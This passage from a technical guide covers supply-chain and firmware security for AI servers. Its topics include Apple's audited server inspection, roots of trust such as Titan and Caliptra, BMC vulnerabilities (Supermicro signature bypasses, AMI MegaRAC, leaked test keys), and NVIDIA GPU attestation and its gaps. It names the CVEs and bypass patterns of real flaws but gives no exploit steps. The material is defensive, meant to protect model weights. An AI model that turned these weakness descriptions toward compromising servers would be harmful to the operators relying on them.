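On 25 June 2026, EY gave an opinion with "reasonable assurance", an auditing term for high but not absolute confidence, that Apple's controls over this process were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. An earlier EY report, dated 4 February 2026, reached the same conclusion for the year to 31 July 2025, so the two together cover 21 months. Apple issues a new report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. Because consecutive reports overlap by nine months, a series of favourable reports contains less independent evidence than the number of reports might suggest.

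The audit's coverage of physical security has a large gap. Apple keeps some of the servers in data centres that belong to Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which rent space to many customers. These companies control access to the buildings, and EY did not test their controls. Apple reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year. An intruder at one of these sites could reach a server after it had passed every check, which makes the tamper switch very important.

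EY also gives no opinion on Apple's overall cybersecurity programme or the integrity of its AI services. It warns that controls may fail because of flaws in a manufacturer's design, a breakdown at a supplier, or persistent, technically advanced attackers, which are the main threats a supply chain inspection has to address. The audit is good evidence that Apple's staff followed the procedure, but weak evidence that the procedure would catch a well-hidden implant. EY does not report trying to get an altered server past the inspectors. EY also restricts use of the report to Apple, certain security researchers and Apple's business customers, so buyers of other companies' servers cannot rely on it.

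### What Apple gains by designing its own servers

Apple designs the chip, the server and the operating system, so it can add a tamper switch, decide what the factory photographs, and obtain the exact layout of every board. Its engineers can tell whether an unfamiliar component is legitimate without asking a supplier. Apple also makes the phones and laptops that reject uncertified servers. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that Apple had begun shipping the servers from a facility in Houston to its data centres, which should shorten the custody record for American sites.

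Most buyers have none of this. They receive a server that Dell or Supermicro designed around NVIDIA's boards, and the detailed layouts are usually confidential. They can ask for photographs of each board before shipment, but a small customer may not get them.

Apple gave up part of its advantage in June 2026, when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes different protections for these machines. Apple keeps a ledger of all the hardware, similar to Microsoft's. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation must also rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor's chip should not be enough to defeat the attestation. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that users now have to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains.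 EY's latest audit period ended before Apple announced the expansion, so its opinion does not cover how well the new protections work.

### Admitting a machine to the network

Other buyers can copy Apple's certificate ceremony without designing any hardware. The buyer sets up its own certificate authority, the system that signs certificates, and keeps it offline. Once a server passes every check, the authority signs a certificate for a key that the server's TPM protects. The network switches accept only machines that prove they hold a certified key.

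The people who approve the certificate should come from different teams, such as purchasing, security and data-centre operations, so that neither an operations manager under pressure to fill a rack nor a bribed inspector can admit a server alone. The approval record should list each server's serial number, the checks it passed and the names of those who did them, so that staff can trace every affected machine if a check later turns out to be faulty.

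A server should stay in the locked area until it is in its rack. If it spends a month in an ordinary storeroom after inspection, the buyer has to check it again. The certificate is tied to one TPM, so a server that gets a new motherboard usually loses its access and has to go back through quarantine.

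## Verifying the firmware

A server that has passed every physical inspection can still run altered firmware, or genuine firmware with a known flaw. Staff can detect altered firmware by comparing it with the maker's original. That comparison can't reveal a flaw in the original, so they also have to check the version number against published security notices.

### How a server starts

When staff plug in a server, the BMC starts first, from its own flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. When they switch the server on, the CPU runs its UEFI firmware, the modern form of the BIOS, which prepares the memory and finds the other devices. GPUs, network cards and drives also start their own firmware. The UEFI firmware then loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system.

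Each boot stage controls the machine until it starts the next one, so malicious code in an early stage can alter everything that follows. Secure boot and measured boot reduce this risk in different ways.

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks that starts from the root of trust and blocks any code without a valid signature. UEFI Secure Boot, the industry standard, covers only the code that the UEFI firmware loads, such as the bootloader. Checking the UEFI firmware itself requires a mechanism that runs earlier, such as Intel's Boot Guard.

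Measured boot does not refuse anything. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a TPM or another root of trust, which updates a stored value:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Nobody can reverse this formula, so malicious code that starts late can add measurements but can't remove the one an earlier stage recorded for it. A malicious first stage, however, can record any hash, so a trusted component has to make the first measurement.

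If an attacker installs last year's UEFI firmware, which has a valid signature and a known vulnerability, secure boot may let it start. Measured boot records a hash that differs from this year's reference value, but the record helps only if someone checks it or the server can't do its work without the right measurements.

Google's servers work the second way. Each one needs a private key to communicate with the others, and Google encrypts that key so that the server can use it only after starting the approved firmware and kernel. A server that starts anything else can't join its cluster until automated systems repair it. If Google finds a flaw in a kernel, it releases a new version, gives every server a new key tied to that version and revokes the old keys. Google's description of the system dates from May 2024, but in June 2026 Google still listed measured boot among its protections for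 production machines.

### Protect, detect and recover

NIST's SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), sets out three duties for a computer's firmware:

- **Protect:** accept only authenticated updates, and prevent any other changes to the firmware and its critical settings.
- **Detect:** discover when the firmware or those settings have become corrupt.
- **Recover:** restore them to a known-good state.

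Firmware recovery matters most against sabotage, but buyers often focus on theft and may overlook it. A server that detects corrupt firmware and refuses to start is safe but out of service. If a saboteur corrupts the firmware of 5,000 servers and none can restore itself, technicians may have to repair each one by hand.

### What a separate root of trust adds

In a server without a separate root of trust, the CPU and the BMC each have to check their own firmware. Google's Titan chip instead sits between the flash memory and the processors that boot from it. Google's *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* describes the goal as verifying integrity from the first instruction. The paper calls the chip an interposer because it occupies the position an attacker's implant might.

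Titan also helps with recovery. Its power and reset connections are electrically independent of the rest of the server, so faulty firmware elsewhere can't easily switch it off. According to Google's 2024 description of its server hardware, the latest designs can rebuild a whole machine from one working Titan chip.

Google acknowledges that someone with physical access can tamper with the slow connection between a separate root-of-trust chip and the flash memory. Caliptra avoids this weakness by putting the root of trust inside the processor or accelerator. It gives that device a cryptographic identity, measures its firmware and signs the measurements. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra as an open-source project in 2022. Google's architecture uses both Caliptra and Titan.

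| Design | Position | Use in AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | Separate chip between flash memory and processors | Google's production servers |
| Cerberus | Separate chip that checks firmware in flash memory | Microsoft's cloud servers |
| OpenTitan | Open-source design for a separate chip | In Chromebooks by March 2026, with data centres planned next |
| Caliptra | Open-source block inside a CPU, GPU or other chip | Google's server architecture; buyers should ask other makers chip by chip |

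The source for the OpenTitan entry is The Machine Herald's *OpenTitan Becomes the First Open-Source Silicon Root of Trust to Ship* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's announcement. Google's 2024 page already listed OpenTitan as a project used in Titan chips, but that doesn't prove the open-source chip was in Google's servers.

Most buyers can't order a server with Titan or Cerberus, so they get whatever root of trust their vendor has chosen, such as the chips in NVIDIA's DGX B200. The contract should specify which components have a root of trust, what each one checks at startup, and whether it can restore damaged firmware.

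### Comparing firmware with the original

The first task is to list every component that runs firmware. A buyer with 1,000 DGX B200 servers has about 25,000 items to check, so only software can do this reliably.

*Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023), an Open Compute Project specification, describes how a server should check its own devices. The server identifies the devices present, collects measurements from each, and verifies their certificates and signatures. It then compares the measurements with a list of known-good hashes. Depending on the result, it can admit, repair, isolate or disable the device.

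The buyer needs the signed firmware images and the known-good hashes before the servers arrive. The images should come directly from the manufacturer, and the hashes preferably through a different channel, because an intruder could replace both if they were on the same download site. An independent firmware review could supply the hashes.

The hash of a downloaded firmware file often differs from the hash the device reports. The download may be compressed or contain firmware for several components, and a device may measure only part of its flash memory. Buyers should therefore ask for the values each device reports when running the official firmware. If a maker won't supply them, the buyer can install the official image on a spare machine and record the result. Comparing other machines with that record will show whether they differ from the spare, but not whether the spare itself had been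 tampered with.

### Asking the firmware or reading the flash

The quickest check is to query the BMC over the network for the server's firmware versions. Staff can do this for thousands of machines in minutes, and it is a good way to find outdated firmware. It works poorly for finding implants because the answer comes from the firmware under suspicion, and someone who alters BMC firmware can leave the version number unchanged. Palmer and colleagues call a device that gives false answers a "lying endpoint".

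A technician can instead unplug the server, attach a reader to the flash chip and copy its contents. The suspect firmware is not running, so it can't interfere with the copying. But this takes far longer, requires opening the server and can damage the board. Some regions of the flash legitimately differ between machines because they contain serial numbers, settings and logs. The comparison software has to treat these regions separately, and an attacker could hide something in them.

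Reading the flash also shows only what the chip contains, not what the processor ran. An interposer could supply altered code during start-up and pass the original to an external reader. Firmware inside a GPU or a drive may be in memory that an external reader can't reach.

A root of trust such as Titan reads the flash directly every time the server starts, so it offers much of the reliability of a direct reading at the speed of a remote query. The buyer still has to trust the chip and its report. A sensible plan is to query every server, use root-of-trust measurements where available, and read the flash of a random sample and of any server with an unexplained seal or repair.

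### Reinstalling firmware and blocking rollback

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* warns that new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware. Eclypsium sells firmware scanners, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible for servers that spend weeks in transit. Buyers should therefore reinstall current firmware on every component when it arrives, even if the existing version matches its reference value.

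Reinstalling firmware does not reliably remove an implant, because the running firmware usually carries out the update, and malicious firmware could report success without replacing itself. For machines that will hold model weights, staff should write the firmware through the root of trust or an external programmer, then measure it again. They should also reset the settings, because extra BMC accounts or start-up keys may survive a reinstallation.

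A signature check alone won't stop an attacker from reinstalling an old, validly signed version, so many devices also store a minimum version number that can only increase and reject anything below it. Once the minimum is raised, the buyer can't return to an older release if the new one is faulty, so staff should test each release on a few machines before raising the minimum everywhere.

Google's method ties secrets to firmware versions. Titan firmware of version *X* can obtain keys for that version and all earlier ones, but not for later ones. If version 7 has a serious flaw, Google can release version 8 and encrypt each server's new credentials with a version 8 key. An attacker who reinstalls version 7 can't decrypt them, so the server can't rejoin the network.

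UEFI Secure Boot uses a list of forbidden code, which someone has to keep current. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) compares Microsoft's copy of this list with the copy on the website of the UEFI Forum, which maintains the standard. The Forum's copy lacked some entries, which left any vendor using it open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months.

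Buyers can test rollback protection by trying to install an old, officially signed version on a spare machine. The device should refuse it.

### Supermicro's signature check

Supermicro's BMCs verify the signature on a new firmware image before installing it. In January 2025, Supermicro fixed a flaw in this check that NVIDIA's security researchers had found. In September, Ivanov (2025) reported in *Broken Trust* that the firmware security company Binarly had bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in another product. Supermicro then released new fixes, which Binarly also bypassed.

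The check relied on a table in each image that listed which parts of the image the signature covered, but it did not verify that table properly. This underlying mistake let someone with administrator access to the BMC install altered firmware that still passed. The accompanying table lists the flaws by CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability.

| Disclosed | Flaw | Motherboard Binarly tested | Version with the fix |
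|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | X12STW-F | 01.06.17, later bypassed |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | X12STW-F | 01.07.09, later bypassed |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | X13SEM-F | 01.05.02, later bypassed |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | X12STW-F | 01.08.08 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | X13SEM-F | 01.06.10 |

Neither motherboard is a GPU board, but Supermicro uses the X12STW-F's type of check in a wide range of products. Owners of other models have to look up the fixed version for their board.

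The root of trust that Supermicro advertised for the X13SEM-F didn't stop the attack because it checked only the BMC's bootloader at start-up. A modified kernel then ran without further checks. Ivanov also found that the board accepted a downgrade from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. A buyer who asked only whether the server had a root of trust would have been told correctly that it did, but the answer would have been misleading.

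Ivanov (2026) confirms in *Have you patched?* that the January 2026 versions block the known attacks and prevent downgrades on both boards. Two weaknesses remain. Supermicro did not replace its signing keys, and on the X13SEM-F it put the new checks in a less protected part of the BMC's software, where an intruder with full control of the BMC might bypass them.

### A remote flaw in genuine firmware

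AMI, an American firmware company, supplies BMC software called MegaRAC to many server makers. SecurityWeek names Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia among the companies whose devices use AMI's BMC products. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a MegaRAC flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. It lets an attacker skip the login and create an administrator account.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in the HPE Cray XD670, an AI server with eight GPUs, and in the Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U. It also found the flaw in an ASRock Rack device by analysing the code without running it. An intruder could use it to install malware, alter firmware, damage the motherboard or restart the server endlessly. About 1,000 potentially vulnerable BMCs were reachable from the internet.

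The Hacker News (2025) dates AMI's fix to 11 March. AMI's customers then had to build it into their own updates, and HPE and Lenovo published notices. Data centres had to take servers out of service to install the updates.

Eclypsium knew of no attacks at the time of disclosure. On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for US federal agencies to apply the fix or stop using the product. CISA did not publicly identify the attackers or their targets, so the scale of the attacks is unknown.

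This firmware came unaltered from the manufacturer, so its hash would have matched the reference value. A buyer could have found the problem only by comparing the version with security notices from AMI or the server maker, and neither had published a notice about it before March 2025.

### Findings from 2026

Researchers have continued to find BMC flaws. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. runZero's scans also found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. In September the company disclosed further flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to products such as MegaRAC. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports that they include a critical login bypass. Buyers can check open-source firmware for flaws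 themselves, but opening the code evidently does not prevent flaws.

Old flaws also persist. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reports that researchers at Lava found more than 36,000 exposed BMCs with a weakness in IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers.

In October 2026 a flaw emerged in EDK II, the open-source code on which most UEFI firmware is based. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, gives the flaw, CVE-2026-97631, a severity of 9.5 out of 10. The flaw lets an attacker run code before defences such as Secure Boot take effect. That code runs only once, but it can install other code that runs every time the machine starts.

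Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google discovered the flaw and arranged to keep it secret until January, but AMI published a fix and a description of the problem in September. This could help attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. The fix still has to pass from EDK II through firmware suppliers and server makers to each data centre. The flaw is in networking code, so buyers who start servers over a network should use an isolated network until the fix arrives.

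GPU boards have their own management controllers. CVE-2025-23337, which affects NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, may let someone with administrator access to the BMC also take over the controller on the GPU board (GCVE, 2025). CVE-2024-0114 is a similar vulnerability in the earlier Hopper generation (GCVE, 2025). An attacker who broke into the BMC through a login bypass might then be able to reach the GPU board as well.

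AMD's accelerators have had comparable problems. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes three flaws in the MI300X's management controller that could stop it working or corrupt data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine, that may allow a privileged attacker to run code in its system firmware.

### Isolating the management network

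Buyers can't fix an unreported flaw, but they can limit who can reach it. BMCs should be on a separate network with no route to the internet, and administrators should connect through a few closely monitored gateways. The switches should also stop BMCs from contacting one another. Eclypsium warns that an intruder could otherwise use one BMC to send commands to every other BMC on the same segment and keep all the servers restarting.

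For servers designed by another company, Google routes management traffic through its own hardware, so it doesn't have to rely on that company's login system. This would be a good defence against a login bypass like AMI's. Smaller buyers can get some of the benefit from a gateway that requires its own login.

Isolating the management network does not fully protect the BMC, because the operating system can also communicate with it from inside the server. An attacker could use this connection to exploit the AMI flaw. Buyers should disable the connection if they don't need it, particularly when outsiders rent the whole server.

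### Test keys and leaked keys

UEFI Secure Boot depends on a master key called the Platform Key. Whoever holds its private half can change which other keys the server accepts, and so approve any bootloader. AMI included a test Platform Key, marked "DO NOT TRUST" in its certificate, in the sample firmware it gave to manufacturers. It expected them to replace the key, but many did not.

Binarly's *PKfail* (July 2024) reported that someone had published the private half of a test key in an online code repository, in a file with a four-character password. Binarly scanned tens of thousands of firmware images and found untrusted keys in more than 10% of them. The oldest of these images dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. Binarly listed almost 900 affected devices, and the same keys appeared in both desktop and server products. It found 22 different untrusted keys, but the leak exposed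 the private half of only one.

Installing the manufacturer's updated firmware or replacing the Platform Key fixes the problem. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners for replacing the key. Matrosov and Pagani found no affected devices among those released in early 2025, so publicity seems to have solved the problem for new products. Buyers of older or refurbished servers should still check, which is easy because the certificate contains the warning.

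Binarly also found a BMC certificate marked "DO NOT TRUST" on some Supermicro servers. Supermicro rejected the report, saying that the test key had not leaked and was protected as carefully as its production keys. Binarly agreed that there was no leak but disputed the rest. The key was still in use in May 2025.

Leaked Boot Guard keys are much harder to replace because Boot Guard relies on a hash that the manufacturer sets permanently in the hardware. A leak in October 2022 exposed five private Boot Guard keys, which together with another key affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2023 a ransomware group broke into the computer maker MSI and published four more, affecting 116 devices. Anyone with one of these keys can sign UEFI firmware that the affected machines will accept, and no ordinary update can make them reject it. A buyer who finds that a server relies on one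 of these keys may have to replace the hardware.

Google researchers found that AMD's processors checked updates to their microcode, the CPU's lowest level of code, using an example key printed in a NIST publication. The researchers could therefore forge updates that the CPU accepted as valid. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, affected AMD's EPYC server processors, and AMD released new microcode to fix it.

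A valid signature shows at most who approved the code, not that the code is safe or that the key is still secret. Buyers should therefore ask each vendor where it keeps its signing keys, which products share them, and how it would replace a stolen key in servers that are already running.

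## Checking hardware attestation from CPUs, GPUs and other devices

Attestation lets a remote verifier check a device's firmware from a signed report, without anyone opening the server to read its flash chips. The report's usefulness depends on who issued the signing key, who supplied the reference values and what the buyer does with the result.

### Roles in an attestation

The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the main roles and calls what a device reports about itself "evidence".

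| Role | Task | Who does it for an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably | NVIDIA, through the device's certificate |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | NVIDIA's online service, or software that the buyer runs |
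| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The buyer's system for admitting servers or releasing keys |

Attestation is most useful to an AI developer for deciding whether to release the decryption key for model weights. The weights stay encrypted on disk, and a key server sends the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. Birkholz and colleagues list protecting machine learning models as an example use of attestation.

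They also warn against accepting every healthy device from a given manufacturer, because a GPU in someone else's data centre can also be genuine and have correct firmware. The verifier therefore needs a list of the devices the buyer owns, which can come from the as-built records or platform certificates.

### How a device gets its signing key

If a device used one permanent key to sign its reports, malicious firmware that obtained the key could sign false reports forever. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a Trusted Computing Group standard, reduces this risk by making the key depend on the firmware.

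The chip contains a random secret that only its fixed boot code can read. When the chip starts, the boot code hashes the first piece of replaceable firmware and computes a new secret:

secret 1 = f(device secret, hash of firmware 1)

Here *f* is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from the result to the device secret. The boot code passes secret 1 to the first firmware and blocks access to the device secret until the next restart. The first firmware does the same for the next piece:

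secret 2 = f(secret 1, hash of firmware 2)

Each secret produces a private key and a matching public key. Before one stage hands over control, it signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and the hash of its firmware. The last key in the chain signs the attestation report.

If an attacker changes firmware 2, its hash changes, so the device computes a different secret 2 and a different key. The altered firmware can't recover the old key because it never has access to secret 1. It can sign a report with its new key, but the certificate for that key contains the wrong hash.

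The chain still has to start with a certificate from the factory. Palmer and colleagues separate a device's identity key, which the maker certifies and which should not change in the field, from its attestation key, which the owner can replace. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar arrangement for the BlueField-3 network card. The factory stores one certificate in write-protected memory, and the card generates further certificates in temporary memory every time it starts.

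### How components report to one another

A server contains parts from many companies, so it needs a common way to request evidence from them. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the industry group DMTF, defines the messages. The requesting component first agrees with the device on a version and a set of algorithms. It then fetches the device's certificate chain, sends a random challenge and requests signed measurements, each with an index number. The two can also set up an encrypted connection.

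SPDM messages can travel over a server's internal management connections, so a BMC can query a network card even when the operating system is off. NVIDIA supports SPDM attestation in its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip. NVLink is the company's high-speed connection between GPUs.

SPDM standardises how a device delivers its measurements, but the verifier still needs reference values to know whether they are good.

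### Checking one NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA designed its GPU attestation for confidential computing. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM), which is a VM inside a TEE on the CPU, and uses a GPU with its own protected mode. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that a verifier returns, and together with the company's other documentation it gives the following sequence:

1. **Mode:** The customer's software confirms that the GPU's confidential mode is on.
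2. **Challenge:** The software generates a nonce, a random 32-byte number for one-time use, and sends it to the GPU through the driver.
3. **Report:** The GPU signs its measurements together with the nonce.
4. **Signature:** The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it expects and that the signature is valid. An old report fails here because it contains an old nonce.
5. **Certificates:** The verifier follows the GPU's certificate chain to NVIDIA's root certificate. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.
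6. **Revocation:** The verifier asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates. This request has its own nonce, so nobody can replay an old favourable answer.
7. **Reference values:** The verifier downloads two signed manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware in the GPU's flash memory. It checks their signatures, certificates and version numbers.
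8. **Comparison:** The verifier compares each measurement with the reference value at the same index.
9. **Settings:** The result states whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. Someone with debugging access could look inside the GPU.
10. **Decision:** The relying party checks the verifier's signature on the result and applies its own rules.

The customer can send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or use a local verifier, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*.

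Intel's Trust Authority service checks Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs together. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result in which two Blackwell GPUs pass every check, with debugging disabled and driver version 590.48.01. Their device certificates expire on 31 December 9999, so in practice revocation is the only way to withdraw them. The manifests' certificates expire in late 2027, after which a GPU with unchanged firmware could fail unless NVIDIA supplies a newly signed manifest.

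In addition to an overall "true" from the verifier, the relying party's rules should require that debugging is off, that the GPU is on the buyer's list and that the driver is recent enough. The last rule matters because the verifier uses the manifest for whichever version the GPU reports. Old firmware with a known flaw can therefore match its manifest and pass, unless NVIDIA has revoked that manifest. If NVIDIA has only put a certificate on hold, the result contains a warning, and the buyer has to decide what to do about it.

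### What the GPU does not measure

The name "driver manifest" is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. A reply explains that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses (settings fixed permanently at the factory) and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver itself runs on the CPU, so the CPU's attestation has to cover it.

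Checking only the GPU leaves a serious gap. The driver handles data on its way to the GPU, so a malicious driver could copy model weights before they arrive. Intel recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together because the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE to manage the secure connection.

Confidential mode also reduces performance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses of about 1–3% when running well-configured models on B200 GPUs, but 30–40% with some common software settings. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 11–15% more GPUs to finish a training run in the same time, which may deter some developers.

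### When one measurement differs

Suppose seven of a server's eight GPUs pass attestation. GPU 5 returns the right nonce, a valid signature and a good certificate chain, but its measurement at index 9 does not match the manifest. NVIDIA certified the key used to sign the report, so the verifier has good reason to believe GPU 5 is a genuine NVIDIA device in an unexpected state.

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists two likely causes of attestation failure, a developer mode called devtools and an unsupported driver or VBIOS version. A buyer worried about tampering should consider other causes too.

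| Possible explanation | Innocent or hostile | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer left the GPU in developer mode | Innocent | Maintenance log, debugging status |
| The driver or VBIOS version is unsupported | Innocent | Whether other GPUs with that version fail at the same index |
| An update stopped halfway or a fault corrupted the firmware | Innocent | Update log, error log |
| The manifest contains a mistake | Innocent | Whether every GPU with that version fails |
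| Someone turned on developer mode to read data | Hostile | Access log, video of the rack |
| Altered firmware got past the GPU's signature check | Hostile | Whether the mismatch survives a restart in production mode |
| Someone swapped in a GPU with different fuse settings | Hostile | GPU's identity against the as-built record |

Staff should first withhold keys from the server, save the report and repeat the check with a new nonce. They should then compare GPU 5 with the other seven. If all eight had failed at index 9 after an update the night before, an unsupported version would be the likely cause. A mismatch on only one GPU is more worrying, though an interrupted update could also cause it.

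NVIDIA advises restarting the GPU in production mode with supported software. If the mismatch remains, it tells customers to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes. These steps are a sensible way to get back to work, but they don't reveal the cause, and a restart or reinstallation can destroy evidence. If no log explains the mismatch, staff should preserve what evidence they can before restarting anything, and not treat a later pass as proof that nothing happened.

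If a report's signature is invalid, the verifier can't tell whether the report came from the GPU. NVIDIA lists corruption, tampering and a software bug as possible causes. If the device's certificate has been revoked, NVIDIA recommends that the customer stop using the device and replace it.

### From one GPU to a whole server

Each component needs its own evidence, since a good report from a GPU says nothing about the network card beside it.

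| Component | Source of the evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | CPU's own signing system, plus the TPM | Confidential VM, boot firmware |
| GPU | Key inside the GPU | VBIOS, fuses, firmware loaded by the driver |
| Network card | Root of trust in the card | Card's firmware |
| Switch | Root of trust for each main component | Switch firmware and other components' firmware |
| BMC | Separate root-of-trust chip, if the maker installed one | BMC firmware |

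The switch is itself a small computer. For one switch system, NVIDIA lists separate roots of trust for the BMC, the switch chip, the CPU's boot firmware and a programmable chip. A TPM covers the bootloaders and firmware settings.

The number of devices in a rack adds to the work of checking it. NVIDIA's GB200 rack has 279 GPUs, CPUs, network cards, BlueField cards and BMCs, not counting switches and drives. If each device had an independent 0.1% chance of failing its check for an innocent reason, about 24% of racks would have at least one false alarm. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so checking the rack's 72 GPUs takes nine requests.

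One component also has to collect the evidence from the others. Birkholz and colleagues call it the "lead attester", and it adds its own report on how the machine is put together. A BMC suits this role because it can reach most components. An intruder who controls the BMC can't forge a GPU's signature, but can leave out a device or pass on a report from another machine. The verifier should therefore know which devices to expect and treat a missing one as a failure.

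### Showing that the parts belong together

Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU don't prove that the two are connected. Sending both the same nonce shows that both reports are recent, but a dishonest host could have forwarded the nonce to a GPU in another building. Intel's service supports GPUs in a different server from the one that requests the check, so its combined result can't prove that the devices share a chassis.

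An encrypted connection is the strongest link available between a CPU and a GPU. The driver in the confidential VM exchanges keys with the GPU, and then only that GPU can read what the VM sends. This works if the CPU's attestation covers the driver and the driver has checked the GPU's certificate. The GPU might still be somewhere unexpected, but the host can't substitute another one without breaking the connection.

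Another method puts the GPU's result inside the CPU's signed report. On Intel CPUs with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential VMs, the processor measures a VM as the host creates it. The VM can later add its own data to the report, which a separate Intel program checks and signs. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) use this feature in *PAL\*M* to include an H100's attestation result, so nobody can later pair the CPU's report with a different GPU's result. They built a working prototype but assumed that no attacker would physically swap the GPUs.

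For GPUs linked by switches, the verifier can also check how they are connected. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* covers a server with eight GPUs and four switches. The tool confirms that every GPU and switch is in the right mode, checks their evidence, and then checks that they are connected in the expected pattern. Hopper needs this last check because its multi-GPU mode does not encrypt NVLink traffic. According to *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, the mode treats NVLink as trusted and requires the customer to assign all the GPUs to one confidential VM.

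Network cards and BMCs are harder to tie to the rest of the server. The best available check is usually to compare their identities with the as-built record. This catches a swapped card but depends on trusting whoever collects the evidence. A planned solution for some devices is TDISP, an industry standard that lets a confidential VM verify a device and connect to it directly.

### The gap in Blackwell's switch fabric

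Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic, so several customers can share one server without trusting the links. Before each customer's VM starts, a host program called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into groups and programs the switches in the fabric, the network of NVLink connections and switches.

In *The Serialized Bridge* (May 2026), Hang Yin and Kevin Wang of Phala Network studied this arrangement on a server with eight B300 GPUs and two switches. They ran two confidential VMs at once, each with two GPUs, and each VM could see only its own pair. The GPUs in a pair exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, so the fabric worked well when shared.

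Through attestation, a customer could verify the confidential VM, each GPU's report and mode, and the health and layout of the NVLink fabric as seen from inside the VM. The customer could not verify which Fabric Manager program had set up the switches, how the operator had configured it, or the routing tables that determine where NVLink traffic can go, and had to trust the host for all three. A customer with a single GPU connected over PCIe, the standard link for plug-in cards, does not have this problem.

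Yin and Wang did not demonstrate an attack. The links are encrypted, so misrouted data should be unreadable to whoever receives it, and the more obvious danger is probably disruption. But the gap leaves encryption as the main protection, with no independent evidence that the routing is correct.

The gap matters most to companies that rent GPUs. A company that owns its GPUs runs Fabric Manager itself, so it can check the host with measured boot and restrict who can change the configuration. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a VM that can be attested, signing the routing information, and eventually adopting TDISP.

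### Rack-scale systems

NVIDIA advertises that its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, and reports that it encrypts every data connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. If this works as described, an interposer on an NVLink cable would capture only encrypted traffic.

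Encryption across the rack does not by itself prove that all the parts belong to it. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, gave a talk on 23 June about attesting a Vera Rubin rack as a single system. They said that one problem the company had encountered was binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks. They also mentioned inconsistent implementations by different vendors and a lack of standards for attestation policies.

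Before ordering a rack, a buyer should ask NVIDIA whether its attestation evidence identifies every CPU, GPU and switch, and whether it covers the Fabric Manager software and the routing tables. A demonstration would be more convincing than a written answer. The buyer could replace one tray with a genuine tray from another rack and check whether the verifier detects the swap.

### The vendor supplies the keys and the answers

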